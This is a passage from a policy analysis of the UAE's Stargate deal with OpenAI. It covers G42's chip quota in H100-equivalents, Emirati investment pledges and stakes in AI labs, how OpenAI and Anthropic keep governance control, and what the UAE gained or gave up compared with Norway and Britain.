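A GB300 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and an H100 about 2,000 trillion, so each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s:

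35,000 × 2.5 = 87,500 H100-equivalents

That equals 5 percent of the computing OpenAI used at the end of 2025, or between 4 and 7 percent given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's fleet has probably grown about fourfold since then, which would reduce the share to little more than 1 percent. These figures could double, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that carries two of the chips, and the Commerce Department didn't specify which it was counting.

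G42's full quota would be far larger. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, put it at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. If the quota is 300,000 chips over three years, each chip would equal 3.3 to 5 H100s on average, presumably because the later ones would be newer models.

Even the first license would be enough for serious training. With 87,500 H100-equivalents, G42 would need about four months to supply the 246 million H100-hours used to train Grok 4. Grok 4 was a leading model in mid-2025, so a model trained with that much computing might be well over a year behind the frontier, but it would be Emirati. Abu Dhabi's research institutes have already trained smaller models, such as Falcon.

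It is unclear whether G42 may do this. The Commerce Department hasn't published the license's detailed conditions, and G42's contract with OpenAI is also secret. That contract could commit every chip to OpenAI for years. The November 2026 export rule limits G42's renting of computing to Chinese companies but doesn't stop G42 from training a model itself.

Norway got a much vaguer promise. OpenAI wrote that Aker and Nscale would "work to provide priority access" for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, and would offer surplus capacity to users in Britain, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. The announcement specifies neither a number of chips nor a price. Priority access also means less when one customer has taken most of the space. Microsoft's April 2026 order alone would fill about 70 percent of the three buildings under construction at Narvik, and Microsoft already had a contract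 at the site.

In Britain, OpenAI presented the public services, banks and other local users of its models as customers rather than holders of a reserved share of the 8,000 chips it was considering. Britain has its own publicly funded supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. It has about a quarter of the computing power that the first stage of Stargate UK would have provided, but the government can give all of it to British researchers.

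### Paying for chips with investment in America

In return for its chip quota, the UAE agreed to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips it receives, according to The Star. Washington approved the first chips only after the UAE had made concrete investment plans, and later licenses would depend partly on how those plans developed.

The draft that Reuters described also required G42 to build a similar data center in the United States for each one it built at home. It's unclear whether that clause was kept, but OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as "dual investments", one in Abu Dhabi and one in Stargate's American sites. Neither company has said how much the UAE will put into those sites. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but hasn't broken the sum down by project.

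Computing equipment for the first 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi should cost about $6 billion. At that rate, 500,000 chips a year would cost roughly $30 billion. If the UAE has to match every shipment, including those to American companies, it would invest about $30 billion a year in the United States, five times the $6 billion worth of chips that G42 would receive.

The UAE owns what it buys with the money and may profit from it, so the money isn't a fee. But an investment in a Texas data center gives the UAE less control than one in Abu Dhabi, because the Texas building is subject to American law and the UAE can't cut off its electricity.

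### Shares in the labs

Emirati funds also own part of the labs. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, also chairs MGX, so he oversees both OpenAI's landlord in Abu Dhabi and one of OpenAI's shareholders.

MGX's total holding in OpenAI isn't public, but its most recent known purchase was small relative to the company. In March 2026 it co-led a $122 billion round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026)). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) listed MGX among eight investors in a portion worth about $10 billion. Even if MGX had supplied that whole portion, it would have bought only about 1.2 percent of OpenAI.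 Quartz (2026) reported that MGX had also invested earlier, when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion.

MGX helped lead an Anthropic funding round in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet*, 2026) and joined a $65 billion round in May. According to Semafor, Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds but later changed its mind.

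Saudi Arabia's Humain is also both a host and a shareholder. It invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026 and called itself a "significant" minority shareholder, according to Fortune (2026). After SpaceX absorbed xAI, Humain's stake became SpaceX shares. The original $3 billion is less than 0.2 percent of the $1.77 trillion valuation at which SpaceX planned to list, although the shares may have gained value since.

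#### Who gets a vote

Owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic brings little formal power over what they train. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the shares, slightly more than the foundation, but couldn't appoint a director.

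OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) makes this hard to change. The foundation must approve most new shares that would carry a vote on directors. Safety testing is one of the main areas where Phillips-Robins and colleagues hope hosts will gain a say, but on safety and security OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not its investors' profits. A committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model.

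Anthropic's founders are keeping control in a different way. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its stock market listing, a trust elects most of the directors, and a single share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. According to the filing, buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that Amazon and Google own a class of Anthropic stock that normally has no vote. Both companies supply Anthropic with far more computing than any host state does, but even they haven't gained formal control by combining investment with infrastructure.

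The published evidence therefore shows that MGX has financial stakes, but not that it has a board seat at any lab. EnterpriseAM said it was unclear whether the investments would bring one. OpenAI's list of directors includes nobody from MGX. Large investors often negotiate private rights to information, which would be valuable to a host government, but no such right for MGX is publicly known. The only documented board seat between the two countries' AI companies is the one G42 gave Microsoft (TBPN Digest, 2025).

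#### The funding round of late 2026

OpenAI was seeking more money when its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Abu Dhabi in November 2026. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that funds in the region were discussing a possible round of $20 billion to $30 billion. On December 2, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had extended a $20 billion round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If Emirati funds supplied the whole round, they would get about 1.6 percent of the company.

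No report describes the investment as a condition of the agreements OpenAI signed during the visit. But OpenAI was selling its services to Abu Dhabi's government and state companies while trying to raise money in the same region, and a company that has trouble completing a funding round has more reason to listen to its investors.

### Access to models, and what people learn

The best-known promise to Emirati residents is unclear. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that the UAE would be the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide". People there could already use ChatGPT, and the announcement doesn't promise them a free subscription.

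The agreements of November 2, 2026 are more concrete. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a report from the UAE's state news agency, lists four:

- The government's permit-checking pilot ties each result to a rule and leaves the final decision to officials.
- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use the models across its operations.
- The sovereign investor Mubadala will use them to find investments and assess risks.
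- G42's subsidiary Inception42 will work with OpenAI for five years to bring the models to government, businesses and schools.

ADNOC's system, like the permit pilot, uses chips inside the UAE. These services could save a good deal of work. In April 2026 the government set a target of using AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, according to EconoTimes. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished Stargate site will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models, The Straits Times reports.

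But this kind of access also gives the lab and Washington more power over the host. If ADNOC and the permit office depend on OpenAI's models, an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would disrupt the oil company and food imports at the same time. Each new service makes the UAE less likely to risk a dispute with its tenant.

The evidence suggests that the UAE will mostly learn how to use AI. Inception42 will combine its consulting with OpenAI's engineering to build products for large Emirati organizations. Inception42's staff could learn a lot about adapting finished models to local work, which would still be useful if the UAE changed suppliers. Abu Dhabi also planned to train 20,000 government employees in AI by the end of 2026, although that program isn't part of the published Stargate terms.

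Training a frontier model takes different skills from building and running a data center, such as designing experiments and keeping a run stable across tens of thousands of chips. OpenAI's researchers can do that work from California. More than 5,000 people were putting up buildings at the Abu Dhabi site in late 2025, but a finished data center needs far fewer workers. G42 will gain experience with power and cooling on a very large scale, but the published agreements contain no promise to place Emirati researchers on OpenAI's training teams or to teach them OpenAI's methods.

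### What the UAE gave up

In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. During the Biden administration, G42 had already agreed to give up its ties to Huawei to clear the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, though some Pentagon officials doubted that it would do so completely. The public accounts don't define "AI ties", so it's unclear whether Emirati companies may still run Chinese models that anyone can download.

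The UAE lost little computing by agreeing. The Star reports that in July 2025 Huawei was offering Gulf customers a few thousand older-generation chips, plus remote access to better systems in China. Nvidia's chips were better, and Washington was discussing hundreds of thousands of them.

The UAE's larger loss was bargaining power. Trump's advisers had supported the deal partly because they feared the UAE would otherwise turn to Huawei. The UAE got the chips by giving up that alternative, but this weakened its best argument for the next delivery. It could try to revive its Chinese ties, but Washington could stop approving chips long before Chinese companies could replace them.

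Norway and Britain made no comparable promise about China in the published terms of their projects. Norway's main contribution is cheap hydropower, which other industries at Narvik can't use once it goes to a data center.

### Money and chips compared with location

The UAE has most clearly gained influence over US export policy. Before Trump's visit in May 2025, American officials at one point planned to approve about 100,000 advanced chips a year for the country. The figure later rose to 500,000, and some officials thought Washington had received too little in return. Hawkins and colleagues at Bloomberg reported that the $1.4 trillion pledge had helped the UAE's case. Money and diplomacy seem to have achieved something that offering a site alone would not have, since other countries also have land and electricity.

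There is no similar evidence that Emirati money has changed how a lab trains its models. The closest case is Anthropic's reversal on Gulf investors, which shows that a lab can set aside its principles when it needs capital. But the reversal changed whose money Anthropic would take, not how it built its models.

Withholding money is an easier threat to use than shutting down a data center. MGX, which raised $49 billion for a fund that closed in July 2026, could decline to invest in a lab's next round without breaking a contract or damaging its country's reputation as a host. Refusing to invest $5 billion would involve about four times as much money as a three-month cutoff of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. But other investors could replace MGX. The Singaporean fund GIC (2026) helped lead Anthropic's May round, in which MGX had a lesser role, without Singapore needing to host a Stargate site.

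An investor also has the most leverage before it pays. Afterward it owns a small stake, which may give it little influence even when the shares carry votes. In mid-2025, for example, Norway's sovereign wealth fund owned about 1.35 percent of Microsoft, which is now the tenant at Narvik. Later that year the fund voted against keeping Satya Nadella as chairman and for a report on human rights risks, and lost both votes.

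Reserved chips are worth more than shares to a state that wants to make its own decisions about training. If G42 ran 35,000 chips itself, it could choose the model, the data and the safety tests, and keep the weights. It would still need American permission to replace the chips and a team able to use them. At the rental value Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, 35,000 chips bring in roughly $140 million a month, so using them for four months to train an Emirati model the size of Grok 4 would cost G42 about $560 million in lost rent from a tenant.
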